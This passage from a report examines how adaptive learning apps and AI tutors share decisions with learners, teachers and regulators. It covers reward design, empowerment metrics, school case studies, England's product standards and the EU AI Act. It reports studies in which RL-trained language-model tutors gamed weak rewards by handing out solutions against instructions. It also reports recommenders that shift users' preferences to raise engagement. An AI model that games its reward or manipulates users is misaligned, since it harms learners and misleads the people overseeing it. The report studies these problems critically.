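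The questionnaire also measures students' perceptions of their agency. Heilala and colleagues note that students in the same course can disagree completely about how much they can influence it. Some may have misunderstood the rules, or the teacher may listen to some students more than others, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its developers validated it with students at one Finnish university, so a school would need to validate it again before using it to judge a maths app for twelve-year-olds. Students' reported agency also correlates with course satisfaction and learning outcomes, but that could be because contented students rate everything more highly.

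### Who decides what Maya practises next?

With the Agency Allocation Framework, researchers describe how a system distributes a decision instead of asking learners how it feels. Borchers and colleagues set out five steps:

1. Specify the decision.
2. Identify who takes part in it, and who can start, refuse or override it.
3. Describe how the system presents the options, including defaults, constraints, timing and explanations.
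4. State what counts as evidence, what remains unobserved and who is accountable for the results.
5. Set the time horizon for judging the consequences, from a single task to several years.

Their worked example is about what a learner does when she gets stuck on a problem. The table applies the same steps to the question "what do I practise next?" in two invented versions of Maya's app.

| Step | Automatic version | Choice version |
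|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which skill to practise after each exercise | The same |
| Authority | The software picks. Maya can only stop. Her teacher can reopen a skill. | The software suggests three skills. Maya picks one or searches for another. Her teacher can require a skill. |
| Presentation | The next exercise opens after three seconds, without a reason | Three skills appear in random order, each with a reason, and Maya can go back |
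| Evidence and accountability | The log has her answers but not what she would have preferred. The company is responsible for the sequence. | The log also has the skills she saw, picked and rejected, but not why. The company is responsible for the suggestions, and Maya for her choice among them. |
| Time horizon | This week's answers, the June test, and how well she plans her revision without the app | The same |

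Maya might do twenty exercises in either version, so counting exercises would not distinguish them, but the second and third rows do. Those rows also show how easily a designer could undo the difference. If the choice version highlighted one skill and opened it automatically after three seconds, Maya would still have the authority to pick another, but she would probably use it far less.

The fourth row raises a problem of blame. If none of the three suggestions suits Maya and she does badly, the company could still blame her choice. Which version looks better can also depend on when the results are measured. The automatic version might do better on this week's answers because the software picks well, while the choice version might do better in June if Maya has learned to plan.

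The framework produces a description, not a score, and it doesn't show which version is better. Borchers and colleagues compare it to preregistration, in which scientists write down their plans before collecting data so that others can check them. Two researchers could still fill in the table differently, and the paper recommends testing how often they agree.

This position paper argues for its framework without testing whether the framework improves research or design. It draws on a review of ten studies from one conference, Learning at Scale. Only one, the study of a Python course with three versions, had human learner agency in its title. Borchers and colleagues conclude that none of the ten turned agency into a distinct, measurable concept. That seems a little harsh on the Python study, which was designed to vary how much choice learners had.

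### Rewarding learning that lasts

The most obvious change to the objective is to reward what a learner can do weeks later in place of what she clicks today. One possible formula adapts the normalised gain from the Crystal Island study:

reward = (unaided score after six weeks − starting score) ÷ (maximum score − starting score)

Streaks and easy exercises would increase this reward only if they helped the learner to learn.

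None of the trials described so far trained a system on a delayed reward from real learners. The prayer app linked its recommendations to learning outcomes but measured those outcomes within the same two weeks. In the Taipei trial, Chung and colleagues judged their algorithm by a written exam at the end of the course, which was too late to guide it. The algorithm instead maximised each student's predicted performance in the current module.

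Delayed measurements are rare even as a way of judging tutors. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Ten measured how much people learned, and only one of those tested whether they could apply it to new material or remember it after a delay. Some of the other studies had different aims, such as building simulated students, but even among the 34 that recorded some result for a learner or a task, only that one tested either.

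Adak and colleagues explain that designers prefer quick, frequent rewards because they are easy to learn from, while delayed outcomes are noisy. But frequent rewards are also easy to exploit and less close to real learning. By the same rule of thumb as for retention tests, measuring a delayed outcome would take about 16 ÷ d² learners for each version of an app, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. If a better hint raised scores by 0.02 standard deviations, detecting the gain would take about 40,000 learners per version. A company could instead predict the later score from this week's behaviour, but that prediction would be a new proxy metric.

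General-purpose assistants have a similar problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment. It suggests that developers investigate training on long-term outcomes instead.

Rewarding the software for lasting learning would remove its incentive to keep Maya on easy exercises, but it would not give her any decisions to make. If the software chooses better than she does, it will earn the highest reward by making every choice itself.

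### Requiring a minimum of choice

A constraint can protect some choice without putting a value on it. Designers keep learning as the objective but rule out certain ways of achieving it:

maximise expected learning, provided that the learner can choose between at least three skills

An app that must offer learners a choice of three skills could meet that rule with options that are of little use to them. Suppose one exercise would raise Maya's expected test score by 0.30 points if it were on subtraction, 0.27 on word problems, 0.26 on division and 0.04 on addition. The app could include addition among the three. Designers could prevent this by requiring every option to offer at least 80 per cent of the best expected gain, which here is 0.24 points. Maya would then choose between subtraction, word problems and division. Even if she picked at random, her average gain would be 0.277 points per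 exercise, only 8 per cent below the best option. If having a choice led her to do 10 per cent more exercises of similar value, her total gain would be higher than if the app had always assigned subtraction.

This depends on the software's estimates being roughly right, and none of the experiments described here has tested the rule with learners. The closest evidence is the simulation in which Noh and colleagues blocked mastered skills and left the others open.

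Another kind of constraint requires learners to vary what they do. In Taipei, every student had to complete at least two "medium", two "hard" and two "very hard" problems in each module, out of about 15 required problems. Chung and colleagues applied this rule to both groups to make their practice comparable, so the trial can't measure its effect. Such a rule can also reduce choice, because students who want to stay with easy problems can't. Borchers and colleagues discuss minimum exposure to important content to keep personalisation from shutting some learners out of demanding material, but acknowledge that it can conflict with giving individuals more say over their paths.

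The two kinds of rule can work together. *Who Decides?* (2026), a paper comparing digital education systems, cites research on recommenders that limit a learner's overall path but let her choose the resource for each step. A school could require Maya to cover all four fraction skills by June and let her decide the order.

### Protecting what the learner wants

Software that optimises engagement over a long period can gain by changing what people like, as the simulated recommender did. One response is to reward content that people would also have valued if the software had not influenced them. Carroll and colleagues used this objective:

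value by current preferences + a × value by initial preferences + b × value by "natural" preferences

The weights a and b set how much the last two terms count, and in the simulation all three terms counted equally. Ideally, "natural" preferences would be those a person would develop if she could see and consider everything available. Nobody can observe these preferences, so the researchers used those that simulated users developed under random recommendations.

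Adding the extra terms cut the long-term recommender's engagement score by about 30 per cent, to 5.28, and raised the value of its recommendations, measured by users' initial preferences, from about zero to 6.21. A company would have to give up a lot of engagement for that benefit.

A maths app would also need a different comparison. A child given random exercises will find many of them far too hard and may well come to dislike maths, so her preferences would be a poor standard. The preferences of similar pupils in ordinary lessons might be a better one.

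A penalty on all unusual changes would also discourage welcome ones, such as coming to like fractions. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system must learn about a user's meta-preferences, or preferences about what to prefer, to tell welcome changes from manipulation. For example, Maya might dislike word problems but wish she enjoyed them.

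*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that a system try to improve a person's estimated well-being within limits set by her meta-preferences. These would determine how far the system could shift her preferences and beliefs, and whether it could set her short-term wants against her longer-term values. Someone would still have to find out what her meta-preferences are. A twelve-year-old may not have thought about whether she wants to enjoy word problems, and a learning app could influence her answer by how it asks.

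### Keeping more outcomes within reach

Another proposal avoids the need to work out what people want. It rewards a system for increasing the range of outcomes that a person can bring about, which researchers call empowerment. The standard definition comes from information theory:

empowerment = the maximum of I(action; later state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much a person's action reveals about what happens next. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If Maya has two buttons and each reliably leads to a different skill, her empowerment is 1 bit. With eight buttons for eight skills it is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. If all eight buttons lead to the same exercise, it is zero. Empowerment is also lower when the buttons are unreliable. With two buttons, if the app gives Maya the other skill a quarter of the time, her empowerment is only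 0.19 bits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops a related measure of people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It does not target their actual goals, for the good reason that these change and are hard to identify, and a system that keeps many goals possible does not have to guess the right one.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, turned empowerment into a practical rule for a language model that helps people write code. The assistant should complete the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To train it, the researchers took existing programs, picked a point in each and found the longest continuation for which

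−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

where η is a threshold and another copy of the language model estimates the probability. With η = 4, the probability must be above 1 in 16. If each small piece of text had a 90 per cent chance of coming next, the assistant would learn to write 26 pieces before stopping. If the very next piece had only a 5 per cent chance, it would learn to write nothing.

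Eighteen people tried the empowerment assistant and an ordinary one that wrote short suggestions, without knowing which was which. Fourteen expected to enjoy the empowerment assistant more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the ordinary assistant's, and they deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. This is encouraging evidence that people can prefer an assistant that makes fewer suggestions, but the study did not measure whether they gained more control over the finished program.

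In education, the same rule could do harm. Once Maya has written that ½ + ⅓ = 3⁄6 + 2⁄6, a language model can easily predict the answer, so an assistant that followed the rule would write 5⁄6 for her. An experienced programmer saves time by skipping routine work, but a learner often needs to do that work because it isn't routine for her yet. An educational version of the rule would have to estimate what Maya will be able to do months later without the assistant, which is much harder than predicting the next few words of a program.

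Giving one person more options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's influence over what happens. In a classroom, an app that let every pupil change topic at any time might prevent the teacher from planning a whole-class discussion. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the power of several people into one objective. A school using such an objective would have to decide how to weigh a pupil's options against her teacher's.

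### Rewarding a tutor that guides

Researchers have done more work on the narrower goal of training language models to guide students without giving them the answer. This protects students' control over their own thinking, but not over what they study.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model through conversations with a simulated student, which was another language model. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

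reward = share of attempts solved − λ, if a judge rejected the conversation

reward = share of attempts solved, otherwise

The judges were language models that checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The penalty λ has to be large enough to make guiding the student more rewarding than telling her the answer. If telling leads to success in 90 per cent of attempts and guiding in 60 per cent, telling still earns the higher reward with a penalty of 0.2 (0.70 to 0.60), but guiding does with a penalty of 0.5 (0.60 to 0.40).

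| Tutor | Rise in problems solved (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training made the tutor three times as likely to give away the solution. The penalty reduced this but also reduced the number of problems solved. However, a tutor trained with λ = 1.0 gave away more solutions than the one trained with λ = 0.75. A tutor can also hold back too much. A version of Google's LearnLM, a model specialised for tutoring, gave away the solution in 0.9 per cent of conversations but raised the share of problems solved by only 4.3 percentage points.

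Part of the difficulty was that the student took the test on the same problem and could still see everything the tutor had said. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the simulated student instead gets a new problem that needs the same method, and can see only what it wrote itself during the conversation. The tutor's reward is based on the student's normalised gain, which is the rise in its success rate divided by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 40 to 55 per cent counts as 0.25.

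The tutor receives the gain, minus a deduction for long-windedness, only if it says nothing false and does not give away the solution. Otherwise, it receives a fixed penalty.

Even with the new test, a small tutor trained without the two checks handed over the solution in 61 per cent of conversations, compared with 31 per cent for one trained with them. The simulated student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25). Because the test used a different problem, handing over solutions no longer increased the reward, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so training did not discourage this behaviour. A reward for learning can therefore fail to stop a tutor from doing the student's thinking, even when the test is well designed.

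The training also changed how the largest tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify her reasoning rose from 9.0 to 21.8 per cent of its moves, although they were not part of the reward. But requests for the student to work independently disappeared. The benefit of working alone comes over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one. A student who used this tutor for a year might get plenty of practice at answering questions but little at working without help.

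No real students took part in either experiment. The simulated student is a language model with no lasting memory, and it can't get bored, lose confidence or decide it would prefer another topic. It seems to learn mostly from its own attempts, since tutors that gave away the solution in 83 to 93 per cent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14. Macina and colleagues tested each change with only one training run.

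Like ChatWise, a tutor that always guides may make a student who has already done the thinking sit through questions she doesn't need.

### When the agency score becomes a target

A company could combine these ideas into an agency score and train its software to raise that score. The main objection is Goodhart's law. The score is a proxy too, and software can raise it without giving learners any more say.

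| Score | An easy way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Choices per session | Ask the learner to pick a cartoon guide before each exercise |
| Feeling of control in a survey | Add enjoyable choices that don't affect what she studies |
| Share of recommendations rejected | Recommend worse exercises |
| Empowerment in bits | Add buttons that lead to nearly identical exercises |

The survey example is realistic, since Patall and colleagues found that even choices irrelevant to the teaching raised motivation. Tutoring software has already exploited a weak reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that software tutors with little or no penalty for giving away answers often stated the solution or reduced the problem to fragments such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to.

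One reply is to use the score only for audits and keep it out of training. Macina and colleagues did something similar by using one language model to judge conversations during training and a different one to judge the finished tutor. Adak and colleagues warn that a checking model can share the biases of the reward it is meant to check. They call for independent checks, tests in which people try to make the tutor fail, and evaluation with real learners for claims about learning. Audits also lose their value if staff use them to choose between versions, because a company that builds twenty versions of an app and keeps the one with the best audit score is still optimising that score.

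A harder score to fake is one that researchers collect after they take the software away. They could give Maya a lesson in which she chooses her own practice, as in the Dutch classes, and calculate

planning score = expected gain from the skills she chose ÷ expected gain from the best choices

If a pupil's choices would raise her test score by 0.20 points per exercise and the best choices would raise it by 0.30, she scores 0.67 (0.20 divided by 0.30) on the planning test. Choosing cartoon guides all year would not raise that score much. The planning test is slow, though, and covers only planning. An app could coach pupils to do well on it while making every real decision about what they study.

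The remaining option is to leave some decisions out of optimisation. The software might choose the next problem within a skill, while Maya decides which goal to work towards, when to stop and whether to receive reminders. A settings page alone would not achieve this, because an app still rewarded for minutes could learn to save the most enjoyable exercise for the moment when she usually stops. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* describes an earlier proposal to keep an algorithm from using changes in people's preferences as a means to its objective. Similarly, if designers let Maya decide when to stop, they would also have to remove the software's reward for keeping her there.

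This protects her authority even when she uses it badly, so it suits some decisions better than others. Borchers and colleagues recommend "bounded agency", in which learners make a limited number of decisions that are understandable, have real consequences and are reversible where possible. Under that description, a learner could choose what to practise before Thursday's test but could not drop fractions for good at the age of twelve.

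## How can teachers, schools and regulators limit what a system decides?

A company that leaves a decision to learners can take it back in the next update. Teachers, schools and regulators can set limits that the company can't remove as easily, but limiting the software doesn't necessarily give the learner more say. If Maya's teacher stops the app from moving her on to subtraction, Maya still has no more say than before in what she studies.

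### What a teacher needs to overrule the software

Suppose the app has marked adding fractions as mastered, but Maya's teacher saw her copying the procedure from a friend. The teacher can overrule the app only if she knows what it decided and why, has time to step in, and has permission to reopen the skill.

The reasons can be hard to see. i-Ready is an adaptive program used in American schools. WFDD (2026) quotes a former teacher in North Carolina who had heard that teachers could see which skills a child had mastered but not which questions the child had answered. This is hearsay, and i-Ready's maker replied that rigorous research supports the program. But any teacher who sees only a mastery estimate would struggle to spot the copying. A National Education Policy Center commentary on i-Ready cites the researcher Dylan Wiliam's view that regular assessment helps mainly because teachers use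 the results to change their teaching. If so, an app that acts on the results itself and shows the teacher only a summary may lose much of the benefit.

Finding time to check the system's decisions is the harder problem. If an app chooses 20 exercises for each of 30 pupils in a lesson, a teacher would need 100 minutes to spend ten seconds on each of the 600 choices. She can realistically check only a few, so the software that selects which pupils to show her also influences which decisions she overrules.

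In a 2018 study by Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven, 286 middle-school pupils in 18 classes practised equations with adaptive tutoring software. In some classes, the teacher wore mixed-reality glasses that displayed symbols above pupils' heads, showing for example who was stuck or misusing hints. Pupils in these classes learned more than pupils whose teachers had no glasses, and the gap between stronger and weaker pupils narrowed. This is good evidence that software can help teachers decide whom to help, but the study didn't test letting teachers overrule the software, which continued to choose the problems.

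Teachers, pupils or software could each decide when pupils should stop working alone and join a partner. Vanessa Echeverria, Aleven and others studied this decision and concluded in 2020 that the three should share control. Sharing control among three is harder than between two, because a teacher can take it from the software or from the pupil.

| What Maya's teacher does | Software's control | Maya's control |
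|---|---|---|
| Reopens addition and assigns ten problems | Falls | Stays the same |
| Turns off the menu of skills, so that the app chooses | Rises | Falls |
| Sets the app to offer Maya three suitable skills | Falls | Rises |

Any of these could be the right decision. The teacher may know that Maya has a test on Thursday, or that she always picks the easiest skill.

Teachers aren't always allowed to make such changes. Spotlight PA (2026) describes a sixth-grade teacher in Los Angeles who prefers pen and paper but has to use laptops and online apps for certain activities. A dashboard would not give that teacher the authority to stop using the apps.

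### Pupils who could not refuse

On 5 November 2018, nearly 100 pupils walked out of the Secondary School for Journalism in Brooklyn to protest against Summit Learning, a program that was supposed to let them direct their own learning. It combined an online platform with self-directed study, projects and weekly mentoring. *'Dear Mr. Zuckerberg'* (Sullivan, 2018) reports that pupils complained of spending hours a day at a screen and said it was too easy to pass by cheating. They had spoken to the principal and their parents had phoned the school, but nothing had changed.

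Two organisers, Akila Robinson and Kelly Hernandez, then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, whose philanthropic organisation supported the platform. They asked for a meeting, an independent evaluation and the right to consent before Summit collected pupils' data. The school dropped the program for the two oldest year groups but kept it for the younger two.

*Brooklyn Students Protest Use of Online Learning Platform Designed by Summit Learning* (Genota, 2018) reports that Summit blamed the way the school had introduced the program, saying it had not met requirements that included teacher training and reliable wifi. Hernandez also thought that poor training had caused many of the problems. The protest is therefore weak evidence of how well Summit works in a school that is ready for it, but it does show that pupils can have some control within a platform and still have no way to refuse it.

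Summit also argued that 90 per cent of schools stayed with it each year. Chalkbeat's *Summit Learning, the Zuckerberg-backed platform, says 10% of schools quit using it* found a less favourable figure in the company's own records. Summit had averaged the rates for three years, so the first year, with 19 schools, counted as much as the third, with 338. When Chalkbeat counted every school equally, 18 per cent had left within a year. If that rate continued, the share of schools remaining after n years would be

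0.82ⁿ

which is 55 per cent after three years and 45 per cent after four. Still, most schools renewed each year, and some of those that left had only been trying the program out. A superintendent in Kansas told of greater engagement and more contact between teachers and students. Summit Learning pointed to a University of Michigan report in which students in the program scored significantly higher in reading and maths than students outside it. But there was almost no other external research, and Summit had decided not to go ahead with a study that it had paid Harvard researchers to design.

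A high renewal rate would not answer the pupils' complaint in any case, because the schools decided whether to renew.

Some American parents want the right to refuse school technology on their children's behalf. In June 2026, the school board in Lower Merion, near Philadelphia, repealed a policy that some families had used to opt out of school devices. More than 600 people had signed a petition to keep opt-outs, according to Fortune (2026), but the district argued that it could not feasibly let hundreds of students avoid technology that was essential to the curriculum. Seven families sued in August, and the district denies violating their rights. Two lawyers, one sympathetic to the families' claim and one whose firm represents school districts, doubt that the courts are ready to go as far as the families want (Walsh, 2026, *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech*).

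The dispute is about laptops and tablets in general, so adaptive software is only part of it. Parents would also be the ones to decide whether to opt out, and their child might disagree. The lead plaintiff's son apparently agreed with his father, who says the boy enjoyed doing complicated maths problems by hand while his classmates used their iPads.

Allowing refusals also takes teachers' time. Education Week (2026) describes a Seattle science teacher, Emilie Mosko, who has about 170 students a year, five of whom choose not to use a laptop. The tests were online and hard to print, so Mosko had to reformat each one. Much of that work would be the same for five students or fifty, which weakens the argument that schools couldn't manage large numbers of opt-outs. But a paper test is much easier to provide than a paper version of software that picks a different exercise for every child. Schools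 could reduce this work by asking suppliers for a printable alternative before buying.

### A school organised around the software

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, has handed more of its academic teaching to software than most schools have. Pupils spend about two hours each morning learning core subjects from adaptive apps, and the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Alpha has more than 1,200 students. Adults called guides supervise the pupils. Jennifer Gabler, a parent at the campus in Brownsville, Texas, told CNN that guides encourage a struggling child to work the problem out alone and never teach the academic material.

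This arrangement makes it harder for an adult to notice when the software is wrong. A guide may see that a child is upset, but needs to know some maths to tell whether the child lacks a skill or the app has misjudged her. Gabler is happy with Alpha but would still like a teacher who knows the material to step in when needed.

Some families had worse experiences. *‘What if I told you this school had no teachers?’*, a CNN report by Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson, describes documents from 2023–24 in which about half a dozen Brownsville families raised concerns about the teaching model and the stress of targets set by the software. Some parents said their children stayed up late or did extra hours on the apps to raise their numbers. Jessica Lopez withdrew two daughters in 2024 and said they had lost their curiosity and become focused on metrics. Although the children could choose to work longer,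 they apparently had little say over the targets that led them to do so.

Alpha denies any link between its schools and anxiety. It says the Brownsville campus was then using a confusing mix of school and homeschooling, and that it has since changed its apps, goals and workshops. Gabler's children have done well there, and the youngest loved learning to read so much that she chose to do extra work at home. These accounts come from a few families at one campus, so they can't show how common either experience is.

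Alpha's best argument is that the quality of teaching varies enormously even within a school, whereas a company can improve its software for every pupil at once. Carl Hendrick, one of Alpha's learning scientists, makes this argument in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* Giving a poor teacher the power to override good software would help no one. But a mistake in the software also reaches every pupil at once, and a teacher who knows the subject is one of the people most likely to catch it.

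Alpha's students score well on a widely used national test, but the school has not released the underlying data. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the test system, warns that the scores may reflect who attends. Results are less impressive at a publicly funded online school in Arizona that uses Alpha's model. Its founders predicted that after a year 65 per cent of students would be proficient in English and 60 per cent in maths. The Texas Tribune (2026), in an investigation with ProPublica, reported preliminary figures of 28 per cent in English and 10 per cent in maths. This shortfall doesn't show that the students would have done better elsewhere.

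The same investigation shows that a school's access to public money can depend on which public body reviews it. In 2025, Texas's education board rejected Alpha's application to run publicly funded charter schools. Most of Alpha's private schools in Texas then joined a state voucher program, which pays private tuition with public money. The office running the program checked that each school operated in Texas, had accreditation, had been open for at least two years and gave annual standardised tests. It did not examine the teaching model, because the law did not require it to.

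Families can leave Alpha, as Lopez did, whereas the Brooklyn pupils could not easily leave their school. But leaving means giving up the whole school, so it doesn't help a child who has been set a single bad target.

### England's standards for AI products

England's Department for Education has tried to influence the design of the software itself. Its *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges. The department first published them in January 2025 and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation on 19 January 2026. Schools Week describes the standards as non-statutory, so a company doesn't break the law just by falling short of them, but a school can refuse to buy its product.

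The standards also apply only to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. If Maya's app uses only knowledge tracing and a stock of ready-made exercises, the standards would not cover it unless the company added something like a chatbot.

A tutor that meets the standards does not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. It starts with hints or partial steps and asks the learner to attempt a first step or explain what she understands. It shows a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". If Maya wants to switch to a research or writing tool that gives fuller answers, the product should make switching harder or require her teacher's approval.

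The experiment in Turkish classrooms supports the rule about hints, because the chatbot that gave hints avoided most of the harm that the ordinary one caused. The rule about worked examples has less support. Psychologists have repeatedly found that beginners can learn more from studying a worked example than from struggling with a problem alone. The standards allow exceptions only "in specific cases", such as reviewing prior knowledge, and that doesn't obviously cover someone seeing a method for the first time.

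The product should also show teachers how long each learner uses it and how often learners ask it to do their thinking. Signs of this cognitive offloading include clicking to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of an answer. The product should set default time limits for learners, including hard limits that end the session.

These rules reduce the software's freedom, but they give most of the resulting authority to the teacher.

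| Decision | Learner | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a full solution | Must make a genuine attempt first | Can read reports on offloading |
| Switching to a tool that gives fuller answers | Faces extra steps or needs approval | May have to approve |
| Continuing past a hard time limit | Cannot | Can allow it, with a recorded reason |

A learner with a good reason to break a rule may therefore have to persuade an adult or the software. Maya might work through a problem on paper, get stuck on the last line and want to compare her work with a full solution. The app has no record of her work on paper, so it might count this as no attempt. ChatWise similarly gave mistaken warnings to students who had already done the hard part. The standards leave companies to work out how software should recognise a genuine attempt.

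Monitoring can also make learners cautious. A pupil who knows that her teacher will see every request for help may stop asking, even when a hint would teach her something. The reports might also be wrong. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest actions as offloading. If each of 30 pupils takes 40 such actions in a week, the teacher will get 60 false alarms, and pupils will have to explain themselves or accept a misleading record. A pupil could easily trigger one by drafting her own answer in another program and pasting it in.

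### What the standards say about prolonging use

The section on manipulation lists "designing interactions to prolong use, for increased engagement or revenue" as a way of exploiting users. The words "for increased engagement or revenue" make the company's purpose part of the test. Presumably, a tutor could suggest one more problem because a pupil has nearly understood the method, but not because its designers reward time spent using it. A teacher sees the same message in both cases, so an inspector would have to look at what the company optimises and which experiments it runs.

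Another part of the standards is easier to check from the outside. Products should not change how they respond when a learner tries to end a conversation, and they should not keep asking questions without a clear teaching purpose. They should also avoid trying to "artificially extend engagement or increase usage", which seems to cover both reminders that bring learners back and tricks that keep them from leaving.

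Several common game features would be hard to defend under the manipulation section. Products should not use guilt or fear to motivate people, put social pressure on them or threaten them with loss if they fail to do something. A message that a 110-day streak will disappear at midnight comes close to using guilt, fear and the threat of loss, and a league table adds social pressure. Rewards are acceptable if they are transparent, low-stakes and educationally justified, such as a completion badge, but not if they are tied to social status. A school following this guidance could ask a supplier to switch off streaks and leagues, a change many Duolingo users had asked for.

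### What pupils asked for

Pupils themselves wanted some of these restrictions. In the consultation *GenAI in Education: Have Your Say*, they proposed a "schools mode" for AI tools. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Tim Davies sees that idea reflected in the new rules on hints and full answers. His organisation publishes the consultation's report, so he has an interest in showing that the consultation had an effect, but the resemblance is clear.

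A learner can exercise agency by asking for a limit on herself, as when she gives a friend her phone before an exam. The standards apply the limit even to pupils who never asked for it. That may be justified for children, but it needs a better reason than that other pupils wanted it.

Pupils also wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide it and wanted a part in the decisions. Under the standards, companies should test products with users, including children, but Davies argues that government and students need a stronger role in deciding whether a tool is ready. He suspects many tools now in schools would not meet the new standards. The National Education Policy Center (2023) proposed a stricter system for the United States, in which an independent government body would approve a digital product's teaching methods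 and programming before schools used it, and review them periodically.

It is not yet clear how companies should apply England's standards. In AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*, the department and the University of Oxford invite people to submit imagined examples of products and interactions that illustrate the standards.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and it places extra duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Point 3 of Annex III lists four uses in education and vocational training:

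- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can access
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The second use sounds very much like the loop in Maya's app, which evaluates her answers and uses the result to choose what comes next. A company could argue that "learning outcomes" means something more final than three answers about fractions. It could also argue that a simple formula with values set by experts is not AI as the Act defines it. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

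Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they do only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. An individual mastery estimate fits that description well. A company that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains.

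Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the school must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties cover most of what Maya's teacher needed to reopen addition. They don't guarantee the teacher a set amount of time, although a court might decide that a teacher with 600 choices to check has not had the necessary support.

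Maya herself gets much less. The school must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her. She can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects her, but she has no right to pick a different exercise.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Some bans have applied since February 2025. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to do something they otherwise wouldn't, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Another covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, and has the same harm requirement. A streak that keeps a child on an app for ten extra dull minutes an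 evening would almost certainly not qualify. England's standards set a much lower bar, but they are voluntary.

The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this as applying to biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. A camera that rates how bored Maya looks so the app can switch to something livelier would be illegal in an EU classroom. The ban would generally not cover software that checks the words she types for signs of distress, as England's standards expect.

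### Is the next exercise a decision in law?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent, but people can then usually still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The UK loosened its version in 2025 but kept these two rights for significant decisions. Organisations must also tell people that such decisions take place and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

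Choosing the next fraction problem is hardly significant in that sense, so the two laws probably treat it differently. The table gives the most likely reading of each law.

| Decision | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| A school's app picks Maya's next exercise from a mastery estimate | Probably | Probably not |
| An adult's language app picks a lesson at home | Probably not, since no institution is involved | Probably not |
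| An app chooses the wording of an evening reminder | Probably not | Probably not |
| Software alone places Maya in a lower maths class | Yes | Probably |

The two middle rows include much of what Duolingo does. The rules on high-risk education systems therefore leave out many of the products that optimise engagement most openly, but they cover a school's fractions app that may have no streaks.

Small decisions can also add up. If the app chooses 20 exercises a week for a 39-week school year, it makes 780 choices for Maya. No single choice changes her prospects, but together they could determine whether she has studied ratios before her school sorts pupils into maths classes. Article 22 applies to individual decisions, and it is hard to say which of the 780 she should contest.

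A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may help. The court held that a German company made an automated decision when it calculated a person's credit score, if a lender relied heavily on that score. By the same reasoning, Maya's mastery estimate could count as an automated decision if her school relied heavily on it to choose her maths class, even if a teacher signed the form. She could then ask for a person to review her work, and could point out that the app had counted the answers she copied.
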